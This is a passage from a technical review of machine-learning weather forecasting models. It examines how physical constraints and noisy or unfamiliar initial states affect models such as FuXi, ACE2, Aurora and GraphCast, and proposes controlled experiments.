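Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) followed up with *Investigating the contribution of terrain-following coordinates and conservation schemes*, which checked the rain forecasts against satellite measurements instead of ERA5. They trained FuXi on levels that follow the ground, with and without the corrections, and compared these versions with the constrained version on pressure levels.

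The corrections again reduced drizzle but made almost no difference on days with more than 25 mm of rain. Using levels that follow the terrain helped with heavy rain, although it imposes no physical law. In February 2020, a band of moist air from the Pacific hit the mountains near Vancouver. Five days ahead, the version on pressure levels predicted about 15 mm too little rain on the windward slopes, while both terrain-following versions came close to the measured amount.

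Sha and colleagues think the difference comes from the wind near the ground. Over mountains, a low-altitude pressure level can lie below the surface, where ERA5's values are only extrapolated and its winds are too weak. The terrain-following versions also had 18 levels instead of 13, so part of their advantage may come from finer vertical detail.

### Tying temperature to height

Hydrostatic balance is a local constraint, unlike a global total. Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues (2025), in *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance*, added it to DLWP, a small network with 8.5 million weights. For two neighbouring pressure levels, the balance requires

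(T₁ + T₂)/2 = g·(Z₂ − Z₁) / (R·ln(p₁/p₂))

where Z is the height of each level and T its temperature, adjusted for moisture. The left side estimates the layer's mean temperature, and the right side is the mean temperature that the layer's thickness implies.

The team first tried a hard constraint. The network predicted the heights and the temperature at 850 hPa, and a final step calculated the other temperatures from the bottom up:

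T₂ = 2g·(Z₂ − Z₁) / (R·ln(p₁/p₂)) − T₁

This failed because errors build up from one level to the next. If the 700 hPa surface is 10 m too high and everything else is right, the formula gives a temperature about 3.5 K too high at 700 hPa, 5.5 K too low at 500 hPa and 5.5 K too high at 250 hPa. The error keeps switching sign up to the top level.

The formula is also inexact when the levels are far apart, because the average of the temperatures at two levels can differ from the mean temperature of the layer between them. On DLWP's levels, even ERA5 typically departs from the balance by about 0.3 K between 850 and 700 hPa and about 2.4 K between 250 and 100 hPa. A network that satisfied the formula exactly therefore could not match its training data.

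Subramaniam and colleagues therefore used a soft constraint that tolerates small mismatches. If r is the difference between the two sides of the balance, the penalty is

f(r) = (r/α)² / (1 + e^(1 − (r/α)²))

The penalty is 0.08 for a mismatch of half α and 3.8 for a mismatch of twice α, compared with 0.25 and 4 for an ordinary squared penalty. The team set α separately for each layer from the mismatches in ERA5, then fine-tuned an already trained DLWP in three versions, from lenient to strict.

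The strictest version did worst in training, with larger height errors about six hours ahead, but it made the best long forecasts. Its height forecasts were clearly better than the original's from about day seven, and at 850 hPa their RMSE took about a day longer to reach 60 m. Wind improved less at that level, and temperature and humidity there hardly changed. In the lowest two layers, the mismatch with the formula fell from roughly 0.7 K to less than 0.05 K within a few days, which is smaller than the mismatch in ERA5 itself.

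The fine-tuned versions had more training than the original, and the study reports no version of the original with the same extra training. The extra training probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because all three fine-tuned versions had it and the stricter ones did better. Blur is harder to rule out, because smoother forecasts would also have larger errors at first and smaller ones later, and the anomaly correlation improved only modestly. Energy spectra helped to rule out blur for FuXi, but Subramaniam and colleagues show none. The data the team used to monitor training also included the test years, 2017 and 2018.

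Ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Irma give more direct evidence of better physics. The original DLWP put a patch of very strong wind north-west of the eye, where its height field sloped too gently to support such a wind. The patch coincided with a large hydrostatic mismatch. The most strictly constrained version had no such patch and had slightly stronger winds on the eastern side of the eye. The constraint made the hurricane more plausible but did not correct its position, which was too far north-east in both forecasts.

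Each of the five layers needed its own α and weight in the loss. The weights were ten times larger for the lowest two layers, where the formula is most accurate. In a second experiment, the team gave all five layers the smaller weight and height forecasts still improved, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one careful choice of weights.

### Runs of months and years

The first version of ACE, the Allen Institute's climate model, had no conservation constraints. *ACE* (2023) reports that the model's global water budget was at times off by 0.4 mm of rain a day, compared with a normal total of about 3 mm. Its dry air pressure fluctuated by up to 1.5 hPa but showed no steady drift over several years, so breaking a conservation law doesn't always make a simulation drift.

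Its successor, ACE2, obeys two hard constraints:

⟨p_s − g·W⟩ = constant  and  d⟨W⟩/dt = ⟨E⟩ − ⟨P⟩

The brackets mean a global average, p_s is the surface pressure, and W is now the mass of water above each square metre. Unlike the rule in FuXi, the first equation lets total water change, because surface pressure can change with it. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) ran *ACE2* for 1,000 simulated years, repeating the same seasonal cycle of sea temperatures each year. Total water did not drift, and its seasonal cycle kept the same strength. In 100-year runs of the first ACE, the strength of that cycle had fluctuated unrealistically.

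Besides adding the constraints, the developers changed the training data, the loss, the number of weights and the way they chose the final network, so the result may not be due to the constraints. The constraints also can't be essential for stability, since Subramaniam and colleagues cite another network that ran for 1,000 simulated years without any.

ACE2 conserves air and water but not energy. Watt-Meyer and colleagues explain that the energy budget has more terms, and that physics-based models, including the one that produced some of their training data, don't close it well either. Conserving air and water did not make ACE2 respond correctly to changes in its inputs. When the team let the sea warm as observed but held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level, ACE2 lost much of the warming near the ground. Most of that warming should have remained, because the warmer sea causes it.

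WIND provides a cleaner test, because Aich and colleagues ran the same trained network with and without a constraint. WIND is a diffusion model, so it builds its forecast in stages, 15 in this study. At each stage, the program estimates the finished weather map and calculates its total dry air from surface pressure and water vapour. If the total differs from its value at the start of the forecast, the program calculates which changes to the map would reduce the difference and steers the next stage accordingly. Adding such a rule doesn't require retraining the network.

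Steering hardly affected the accuracy of two-week forecasts. The total amount of dry air stayed fixed for the whole four-year run with steering, but began to drift after about 200 days without it. This gain in plausibility appears only in long runs. Steering fixes the total by design, so the result doesn't show that the simulated weather was better in other ways. The unsteered model also ran for 20 years without the unphysical spikes that appeared in a similar network trained differently.

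The constraint in WIND is approximate because its data don't include surface pressure, so the program has to estimate it from sea-level pressure and temperature. With the study's settings, a steered forecast also takes about eight times as long as an unsteered one. Constraints on water and energy would need data on evaporation and radiation that WIND lacks.

Aich and colleagues also used steering to impose a warmer climate, which is an assumption, not a physical law. They started from the weather before the German floods of July 2021, made the air 2 K warmer and 14% more humid, and ran 24-hour forecasts. When they held the global averages at these values, the heaviest rain increased by 13.9%. When they changed only the starting state, it increased by 7%, because the model drifted back towards the climate of its training data. The first result matches the theoretical increase of about 14%,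 but this is weak evidence of learned physics because the team had imposed 14% more humidity.

### Correct totals, wrong local values

In FuXi, closing an energy gap of 20 watts per square metre over one six-hour step means shifting the temperature by about 0.04 K everywhere, including places where the forecast was right. The global total would still be correct if the model made Europe too warm and Asia too cold by the same amount of energy. Aich and colleagues say that WIND doesn't achieve local conservation.

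ClimODE, a forecasting network from 2024, moves quantities between neighbouring places with the continuity equation:

∂u/∂t = −∇·(u·v)

Here u is a weather variable and v is a velocity that the network learns for it. This step can move u from one place to another but can't create any, although a further learned correction can still change the total. Because v is learned, u may still go to the wrong place. Showing that the equation improves the forecast would require comparing ClimODE with an unconstrained network of equal size and training.

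The clearest negative result comes from a test whose correct answer is known from physics. The atmosphere loses heat by radiation and regains most of it when water vapour condenses into rain. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the heat loss, so if sea temperatures stay the same, rainfall should decrease within a few weeks. Conventional climate models agree. In *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave the first version of ACE the extra heating calculated by a physics-based radiation code, about 0.1 K a day.

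Rain increased when it should have decreased, while evaporation fell. Those two changes can't both continue for long without breaking the water budget. Mahesh and colleagues added ACE2's constraints on dry air and water but found that these were not the main change needed. Closing the water budget forces rain and evaporation to change together, but it doesn't determine whether they increase or decrease.

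The main change was to limit how much of the globe the network could use in its predictions. ACE used spherical Fourier neural operators, which combine information from the whole globe to predict rain at each point. Mahesh and colleagues suspect that, because the tropics are both warm and wet, the network had learned to associate warm air with heavy rain and so predicted more rain when the whole atmosphere warmed slightly. In the new version, a separate small network predicts rain and evaporation from a three-by-three patch of grid columns. Another small network, which uses only one column at a time, helps to predict temperature, wind and moisture.

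With the same training data, the new version got the direction and size of the global change right. An energy calculation provides a simpler test. Heating most of the lower atmosphere by 0.1 K a day adds about 8.4 watts per square metre. If condensation accounts for 81% of the adjustment, as in the physics-based model that produced the training data, global rain should fall by 0.23–0.26 mm a day. Only the new version's response was in that range. The new version kept the conservation constraints, but only because Mahesh and colleagues considered them desirable in a climate model.

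## Whether physics makes forecasts robust to imperfect inputs

Most tests of constraints start from ERA5, which no forecaster has in time, because it appears about five days late. A real forecast starts from an operational analysis with errors of its own. Physical laws might help with those errors, but that depends on what is wrong with the starting state:

- Random noise varies from one grid point to the next and averages out to zero.
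- A systematic bias makes a whole field too high or too low.
- Missing data leave a gap, such as an absent variable or a failed satellite instrument.
- An unfamiliar analysis may be a good estimate of the weather, but it comes from a different system than the one behind the training data.

### Stable forecasts and accurate forecasts

A forecast can be robust to imperfect inputs in two senses. It is stable if it still looks like possible weather, and accurate if it stays close to the weather that follows.

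A program that ignored its input and always printed the average weather for the date would be perfectly stable. Its RMSE would be σ, the normal variation of the weather around that average. A program that printed the map for the same date in a random past year would be just as stable, and more realistic, but its error would be larger. If a and b are the departures of two unrelated maps from the average, then

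E[(a − b)²] = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

so the RMSE would be about 1.4σ. Noise in the input would not change either program's score.

Training on squared error makes neural networks prone to this behaviour. They also don't reproduce the butterfly effect, so they look more robust to tiny errors than the atmosphere is. A robustness test therefore has to check whether the forecast still depends on its input.

### Hurricane Florence with added noise

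Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence*, added noise to the starting state of a forecast by FourCastNet V2. The forecast began on 13 September 2018, as Florence approached the US east coast, and ran for 84 hours. At every grid point, each of the model's 73 variables x became

x + ξ, where ξ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ±αμ and standard deviation βσ

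Here μ and σ are the variable's mean and standard deviation, α sets the bias, and β sets the amount of noise. The experiments used noise levels from 2% to 50%, with 30 runs at each.

Without bias, the predicted tracks stayed about as accurate as the original up to a noise level of 10%. They became less accurate at 20% and above, though even at 50% the predicted storm moved in roughly the right direction. The predicted Florence was too weak and faded too soon at every noise level, including zero, so noise did not cause these errors.

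Noise of 10% is about 13 times larger than a realistic error in 500 hPa geopotential. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical difference of about 25 m²/s² between ECMWF's operational analysis and ERA5 for this variable. Its standard deviation over the globe is roughly 3,300 m²/s², so 10% noise is about 330 m²/s².

But this noise is also easy to remove because it is independent at each grid point. Averaging over a square of 10 by 10 points, about 250 km across, cuts it to a tenth. The errors in a real analysis are smooth over hundreds of kilometres and resemble weather patterns, so averaging does not remove them. The track results therefore show that FourCastNet V2 can filter out this kind of noise, but not that it is robust to the errors forecasters face.

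At noise levels of 20% and above, errors in sea-level pressure shrank during the forecast, which Lizerbram and colleagues count as a strength. Smoothing alone would shrink them, because most of the initial error was noise.

Every run with biased noise produced nonsense within a few steps. The team suspects this happens because the model rescales its inputs on the assumption that each variable has its usual mean. The smallest bias they tried was 2% of the mean, which is about 20 hPa everywhere for sea-level pressure and 5 or 6 K for temperature near the ground. No weather centre makes errors that large, so the result is weak evidence about how the model handles realistic biases of half a degree or 1 hPa.

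Finally, the team started the model from completely random fields. Within 84 hours, most variables had turned into smooth, weather-like maps, and the errors in sea-level pressure had shrunk towards zero. The forecast was stable but not accurate, since the starting fields contained no information about that week's weather. Any map of ordinary pressures would also have had fairly small errors.

Two variables did not recover. Relative humidity at 100 hPa stayed negative in places, and surface pressure kept most of its noise. Sea-level pressure did become smooth, but it is nearly the same quantity as surface pressure over the ocean, so the model output two incompatible values for it there.

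Lizerbram and colleagues suggest that building physical laws into models, as Kashinath and colleagues proposed, could help with such faults. They leave the comparison with physics-informed models to future work. Their study covers one model and one storm, and includes no physics-based model for comparison.

### Weather that grows out of noise

Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, tested more models with much stronger noise. They ran nine AI models for two years from 1 January 2021, then repeated the runs with noise added to the starting state. Noise of 1σ, or one standard deviation of each variable, is twice the highest level in the Florence study. At 10σ, the added errors in sea-level pressure exceed 100 hPa. In another test, they replaced the starting state with pure noise.

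The table covers six of the models. SFNO has the same design as FourCastNet V2, and DLESyM is a small network for long simulations. A dash means the study reports no result.

| Model | Gap between noisy and clean runs, 1σ | Weather maps, 1σ | Gap, 10σ | Maps from pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Levels off | Realistic | Levels off | Realistic |
| SFNO | Levels off | Realistic | Grows rapidly | Realistic |
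| Pangu-Weather | Levels off | Less noisy, but unphysical | Levels off, after longer | – |
| AIFS | Mixed | Severely disturbed | Levels off | Unstructured |
| GraphCast | Grows exponentially early on | Severely disturbed | – | Unstructured |
| DLESyM | Stable, after rapid early growth | – | – | – |

AIFS's apparent improvement with ten times as much noise is misleading. The gap is between a noisy and a clean AIFS run, and it can stop growing because the noisy run has settled into an unrealistic state. The clean run is also a poor reference, because its extreme values of 500 hPa geopotential began to grow exponentially after 16 days. The maps are better evidence, and AIFS's were severely disturbed at 1σ and had no structure when the model started from pure noise.

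A gap that levels off does not indicate accuracy in the other models either. In the noisy runs, the gap typically shrank for a few days as the models removed some of the noise, then grew as the two runs developed different weather. Lehmann and colleagues describe this turning point as a change from dependence on the starting state to "fully generative behavior".

Aurora could even start from a picture of a cat and produce realistic weather after about 50 six-hour steps. Five runs from different noise produced five different sequences of weather, and none of the maps was unusually close to the weather on any single date in the training data, so the model was not simply repeating past weather.

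Aurora is extremely stable even though it contains no physical law. When the team trained small versions of it, changing one part of the design at a time, nearly all of them remained stable.

Another test shows how strongly such a model can override its input. The team gave Aurora and AIFS the real weather of 1 January but labelled it 1 June. Within days, both forecasts were moving away from the January weather towards typical June weather, although the real atmosphere would need weeks to adjust to June sunlight. This might even be useful when the date is wrong, but the same tendency towards typical weather would work against a correct observation of something unusual.

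### Starting from another centre's analysis

A good analysis can degrade a forecast more than noise does if it comes from a source the model wasn't trained on. In *WeatherBridge*, Xi, Su and colleagues (2026) took FuXi, which was trained on ERA5, and started it from three operational analyses, those of ECMWF, the US GFS and the China Meteorological Administration (CMA). They made a ten-day forecast for each day from January to late November 2025. They repeated the forecasts with an adapter, a separate network that adjusts each analysis to resemble ERA5 and leaves FuXi unchanged. The table gives RMSE against ERA5, averaged over the ten days.

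| Starting analysis | 500 hPa geopotential, raw (m²/s²) | With adapter | Temperature near the ground, raw (K) | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 338 | 338 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| CMA | 447 | 403 | 2.50 | 1.84 |
| GFS | 719 | 386 | 3.31 | 1.78 |

An average error of 719 m²/s² is close to the error from always forecasting the normal weather for the time of year. Yet the GFS analysis is good, and its fields should be well balanced because an equation solver helped produce them. The comparison favours ECMWF's analysis, which comes from a newer version of the system that produced ERA5, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

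The size of the initial difference from ERA5 does not explain why some forecasts were worse. In 500 hPa geopotential, the GFS and CMA analyses both differed from ERA5 by about 1.8 times as much as ECMWF's did, but the forecasts started from GFS were far worse. The biggest mismatch was in sea-level pressure, where GFS differed from ERA5 nearly six times as much as ECMWF's analysis did, and CMA about three times as much. Under mountains, sea-level pressure has to be calculated, and centres use different formulas, so part of the mismatch may come from the formulas rather than from disagreement about the weather. The adapter also made CMA's starting geopotential slightly less like ERA5, yet the geopotential forecasts still improved by 10%.

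HealDA, a network built by Gupta and colleagues, turns raw observations directly into an analysis. Its 500 hPa geopotential differs from ERA5 by about 50 m²/s², twice as much as ECMWF's analysis does. FourCastNet 3, Aurora and FengWu all ran from HealDA's analysis without further training. Compared with starting from ERA5, Aurora lost about 12 hours of useful forecast, FourCastNet 3 up to 18 hours and FengWu 18 to 24 hours.

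The errors grew at about the same rate as before, doubling roughly every day. At that rate, doubling the starting error should reduce skillful lead time by about one day, which roughly matches the results. The worse analysis gave the models a less accurate starting point but did not make them fail.

FengWu did much worse with GFS. Xi and colleagues found that its ten-day forecasts of 500 hPa geopotential had an anomaly correlation of only 0.07 when started from the raw GFS analysis, and 0.17 with the adapter. FuXi scored 0.54 when started from ERA5. HealDA and GFS differ from ERA5 by similar amounts in this variable, but HealDA learned to imitate ERA5 and so shares its conventions. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different years and grids, but it suggests that how unfamiliar the input is to the forecast model matters more than how large the input's error is.

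A physical constraint would not obviously help a model trained on ERA5 handle input from the GFS analysis, because the GFS analysis doesn't violate any physical law that the constraint could enforce. The hybrid model NeuralGCM isn't exempt from this problem, since Google also fitted its encoder and column network to ERA5.

More training on the new source usually helps, as it did with AIFS after ECMWF changed its analyses. However, Snell notes that such training ties the skill of the six-week version of AIFS to one source of starting data, and ECMWF keeps a second version trained only on ERA5 to avoid this. In *CSU-PCAST* (2025), a precipitation model even did slightly worse after a short round of training on GFS analyses, perhaps because it absorbed some of their errors. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) instead adjusts the starting state to fit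 the observations, again leaving the forecasting model unchanged.

### When data are missing

During 2022, data from some of the satellite instruments HealDA uses were missing for weeks. Most of its analysis errors rose by only 5–10%, although errors in humidity and geopotential had some large spikes. HealDA receives a map of which places have no observations, so it can distinguish missing data from a measurement of zero. Unlike conventional data assimilation, it has no earlier forecast to use where observations are missing.

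A network can work without a field it never had, but it can fail if a field it was trained on is corrupted. Lehmann and colleagues replaced Aurora's fixed maps of land, soil and terrain with random numbers, and its forecasts degenerated. A small version of Aurora trained without those maps was stable. Aurora had no built-in law requiring terrain to stay fixed, but most of the physical constraints proposed so far wouldn't impose that either.

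### AI models inside data assimilation

Data assimilation is a harder test because the model meets its own errors again every few hours. A common method, the ensemble Kalman filter, uses the differences among many short forecasts to decide how an observation of one variable should change the others. For a single pressure observation, the correction to the 500 hPa height Z is

ΔZ = cov(Z, p) / (var(p) + r) · (p_observed − p_forecast)

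where r is the error variance of the observation and the covariance comes from the ensemble. Suppose that r and var(p) are both 1 hPa², the covariance is 8 m·hPa, and the observed pressure is 2 hPa below the forecast. The filter then lowers the height by 8 m. If the model lets the covariance fade to 2 m·hPa, it lowers the height by only 2 m, and the upper air learns little from the observation.

Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024), in *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, ran this method using only real surface pressure measurements, from which the models had to infer wind, temperature and humidity. Each model produced 80 forecasts every six hours from late August 2021, for two months or until it failed.

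| Model | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UFS, from NOAA | Equation solver | Stable |
| GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, SFNO | Purely data-driven | Unstable within four weeks |
| NeuralGCM, single-forecast version | Hybrid | Unstable within two weeks |
| NeuralGCM, stochastic version | Hybrid | Stable, with height errors 20–40% larger than those of UFS |

In most of the models that failed, small-scale noise built up from one correction to the next. Slivinski and colleagues made GraphCast stable by smoothing the corrections, and the result is the clearest case of a stable model that is not accurate. It matched the pressure observations about as well as UFS did, but its errors in 500 hPa height were two to three times those of UFS, about as large as those from forecasting the average weather. The links between surface pressure and the air above had become too weak.

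SFNO produced realistic weather from random noise in the tests by Lehmann and colleagues, but it failed here. Evidently, a model that can remove a large amount of random noise at once can't necessarily handle hundreds of small, structured corrections.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of hybrid against data-driven models on the same imperfect information, and the only learned model that stayed stable unaided was a hybrid. However, an equation solver does not guarantee stability, since the single-forecast NeuralGCM has the same kind of solver and failed faster than the data-driven models as a group. The two versions differ in grid and training, and only the stable one was trained to produce ensembles. The test included no data-driven model trained that way, so training may explain the result just as well as physics.

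Later systems suggest that the failures were not inevitable. In *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation*, Takeshima, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) kept a coarse version of the data-driven model ClimaX running for two years on real observations from balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites. To do this, they had to partly undo each correction to the spread of the ensemble. The best results came from keeping 90% of each member's pre-observation departure from the ensemble mean, compared with around 80% in similar physics-based systems. Takeshima and colleagues conclude that learned models are less able than NWP models to bring a disturbed state back to realistic weather, but they did not run an NWP model in the same system, so the comparison relies on earlier studies.

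Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, compared ensembles made by GraphCast and by MPAS, a physics-based model. In their system, MPAS produces the best estimate of the weather, and a separate ensemble of 20 forecasts supplies the covariances. They ran the system twice over a month in 2018, once with each model making the ensemble, and assimilated a wide range of real observations both times. With the GraphCast ensemble, the six-hour forecasts were at least as accurate at most heights, and usually more accurate. The GraphCast ensemble needed no extra adjustment, and noise did not build up.

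GraphCast's version was worse near the top of the atmosphere. One likely cause is that GraphCast has no data above the 50 hPa level, so the system had to extrapolate there.

Toedtli and colleagues call the earlier failures the exception, but their own test was much less demanding. Slivinski's team gave the models only surface pressure and let them carry the whole state. Toedtli's team re-centred GraphCast's forecasts every cycle on an estimate that MPAS, a physics-based model, had helped to make, so MPAS may have kept the forecasts stable. Toedtli and colleagues propose letting GraphCast carry the main estimate too, which would show whether it did.

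### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have tested the same network with and without a physical constraint on the same noisy starting states. The claim that constraints make forecasts robust therefore rests on reasoning and indirect evidence.

The closest controlled experiment with a hybrid tests the effect of adding a learned component to a physics-based model, rather than the reverse. *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (Elliott, Arcomano and colleagues, 2025) compared SPEEDY, a simple physics-based model, with a hybrid of SPEEDY and a learned component. Both received the same simulated observations at 11% of the grid points, with random errors of 1 K in temperature and 1 m/s in wind. When trained on ERA5, the hybrid had analysis errors 46% smaller than SPEEDY's for temperature near the ground and about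 15% smaller for wind at mid-levels. When trained on analyses made with SPEEDY, its near-ground temperature error was 2% larger than SPEEDY's.

So learning can add a lot to physics under noisy conditions if the training data are good. The gain is somewhat inflated because the test also used ERA5 as the ground truth. The comparison included no purely data-driven model, so it doesn't show what physics adds to learning.

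### Faults that a constraint could repair

Some of the faults reported in the Florence study have simple remedies. A limit like the one AIFS uses for rain would remove negative humidity at the first step. A rule linking surface pressure to sea-level pressure through ground elevation would keep the two consistent.

Balances can remove part of an error. If a balance is a set of linear equations, one can split the error e in the starting state into two parts:

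e = e_b + e_u

where e_b satisfies the equations and e_u breaks them. A constraint can remove e_u but cannot detect e_b. Take one column of air with temperature and height at 13 levels, or 26 numbers. Hydrostatic balance supplies 12 equations, one for each layer. With suitably scaled variables, enforcing them removes 12/26 of the variance of random noise, which lowers its typical size by about a quarter. That is a real gain, but averaging over 100 neighbouring points removes 90%, and a network can learn to do that without any physics.

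Constraints should help more when an error is smooth but physically inconsistent, for example when a faulty satellite instrument makes a layer of air appear too warm and the heights in the data don't change to match. Averaging would not remove such an error. Checking for hydrostatic balance would reveal it, but not whether the temperature or the height was wrong.

Suppose the analysis puts a hurricane 100 km too far east. Its winds fit its pressure field, its warm core fits the thickness of the layers, and the totals of air and water are right. The error is the difference between two balanced states, so it is almost perfectly balanced too, and no physical constraint would remove it. Much of the error in a modern analysis is probably of this kind, because data assimilation is designed to produce balanced states.

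Enforcing a conservation law can preserve an error in the starting state. If that state contains too much air, a model that holds the total constant will keep the surplus throughout the forecast. An unconstrained network might drift back towards the normal amount, which would make it more accurate, even though removing air from the forecast is physically wrong.

### An experiment that would settle it

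A fair test would use several versions of one network, with the same size, grid and training data:

- one without constraints
- one without constraints, but trained on inputs with realistic errors added
- one with limits on impossible values and closed budgets
- one with a penalty for breaking hydrostatic balance
- a hybrid with an equation solver on the same grid

The second version is an essential control. Elliott and colleagues added noise during training because it can teach a model to return to realistic states. If noise works as well as a physical constraint, any gain in robustness can't be attributed to physics specifically. An NWP model would serve as a reference. Training several copies of each version would show how much of any difference between versions is due to chance.

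All of them would make forecasts starting on a few hundred dates outside the training period, first from a clean analysis and then from faulty ones. For realistic errors, the researchers could take the differences between members of ECMWF's ensemble of analyses and scale them to one, two and four times their normal size. They would then make a second set, taking the height errors from one member and the temperature and wind errors from another. Each variable's errors would be as large and as smooth as before, but the heights would no longer be physically consistent with the temperatures and winds.

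If constraints help by restoring physical consistency, the constrained versions should improve mainly on the mixed set. An equal improvement on both sets would suggest that the constraint helps training more generally. Further tests could raise the temperature everywhere by half a degree, replace humidity with its seasonal average, or start from the GFS analysis.

Observations from weather balloons and surface stations would be a better reference than ERA5, because the networks were trained on ERA5. Besides the extra error that each input fault causes, the researchers should report the size of the forecast's departures from normal weather relative to the real ones. Otherwise, a model could appear robust because its forecasts drift toward average weather.

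Two cheaper experiments could come first. One is to repeat the surface pressure test with FourCastNet 3, which makes ensembles and has no equation solver. If it stayed stable, the solver would no longer be the obvious reason that the stochastic NeuralGCM survived. The other needs only the model that Elliott and colleagues already have. Their hybrid calculates each local forecast as

v = W_p·v_SPEEDY + W_r·r

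where r is the state of the learned component and the two matrices W set how the parts combine. Setting W_p to zero and retraining turns the hybrid into a purely data-driven model, which could then assimilate the same noisy observations.
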